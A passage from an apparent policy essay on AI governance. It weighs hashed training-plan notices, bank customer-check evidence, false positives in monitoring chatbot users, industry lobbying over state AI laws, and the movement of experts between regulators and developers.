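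Alternatively, developers could keep their training plans secret by sending the government only a cryptographic hash of each plan, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single letter of the document. A developer would write the full plan and compute its hash before the run. If officials later investigated the model, the developer would hand over the plan and they could check that it matched the hash. A thief who stole the hash would learn nothing useful, but neither would officials until they asked for the plan, so the developer would still have to send a short notice that a large run was about to begin.

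### What bank checks have cost and caught

Banks have checked their customers' identities for decades, so their records are the best evidence of what a large registration scheme might do. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, published a survey of 19 of them. In one year their staff had reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. The median bank heard back from law enforcement about 4 per cent of its reports. If the same share applied to all 640,000 reports, officials followed up about one alert in 600.

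The institute wanted lighter rules, and its survey may undercount the benefits because an investigator can search the reports for a name without telling the bank. But more independent research is also discouraging. Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that the rules disrupt less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances, and that compliance costs over a hundred times what authorities recover from criminals. His estimate depends on uncertain figures for the size of the criminal economy, and money recovered is a poor measure of the crime that reporting deters.

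The checks have also excluded legitimate customers. A 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network found that about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad had trouble with their banks, mostly delayed transfers, higher fees and demands for more paperwork. About 6 per cent had lost an account. Banks were understandably cautious, since a small charity in Syria earns a bank little money and could expose it to a very large fine.

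A platform could respond in the same way if a law punished it for every dangerous user it accepted but not for any researcher it refused. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by protecting platforms that followed a reasonable procedure, and by giving refused applicants the right to be told why and to appeal.

Checks on the largest renters of computing power are likely to avoid most of these problems. A provider with 50 such customers can examine each one properly, and a customer that rents chips worth tens of millions of dollars can afford the expense of answering. In banking, most of the cost and exclusion came from applying the rules to millions of ordinary accounts.

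Checks on all users of a chatbot would be much more like the checks banks run on their customers. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious harm. If its monitoring finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only one harmless user in a thousand, the platform will report 900 dangerous people and almost 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred will identify someone dangerous.

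A platform can read what the user asks for, while a bank has to guess what a payment is for, so a platform that reports only very clear cases may make fewer mistakes than a bank. But this requires reading users' conversations, which makes the privacy problem worse.

### Whether the leading companies benefit

Several large developers have supported rules that would apply to them. Altman asked Congress in 2023 to require licences. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic backed California's SB 53 in September 2025, although it would have preferred a federal law, and praised the bill for requiring disclosure without prescribing technical methods. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that, on the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI released a governance framework designed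 to match the laws of all three states.

Critics suspect that such companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Some evidence suggests that privacy law had this effect in Europe. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers just after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent, and Google gained market share. But that law covered small suppliers as well as large ones, whereas New York's register gives small rivals a slight advantage by leaving out developers below its revenue threshold. Licensing would be a greater threat to them, as Guha and colleagues feared.

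The leading companies may gain more by keeping the rules weak. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53, which lost safety and liability provisions. This fits the pattern CSIS found across the states, where only modest bills passed. A company that already publishes a safety framework can support a law that requires one, then argue that no stricter law is needed.

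The industry has not been united, however. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, said in a statement from the New York Governor's Office that its supporters had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs to wipe out this bill". He had an obvious interest in presenting it that way. But when he ran for Congress, he was the first target of a political group whose funders included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If the bill had favored the leading companies, people with so much money invested in them would have had little reason to oppose its sponsor.

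Governments and developers also recruit from the same small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing California's law, lists several recent moves in its author notes. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for a national registry, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, is at OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has joined the California office that receives incident reports. An official may therefore one day want a job at a company whose report they are reading. These moves don't show that anyone changed their advice to please an employer, and the state needs people who understand the technology.

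New York's small office is exposed to this problem too. Developers pay for it through compulsory charges, so a company can't punish the office by withholding its share. The office depends on developers more for information, because it will often have to ask a developer's engineers what a filing means. The centre at Binghamton could give it a second opinion if the centre's scientists can see unreleased models and don't rely on the developers for grants.
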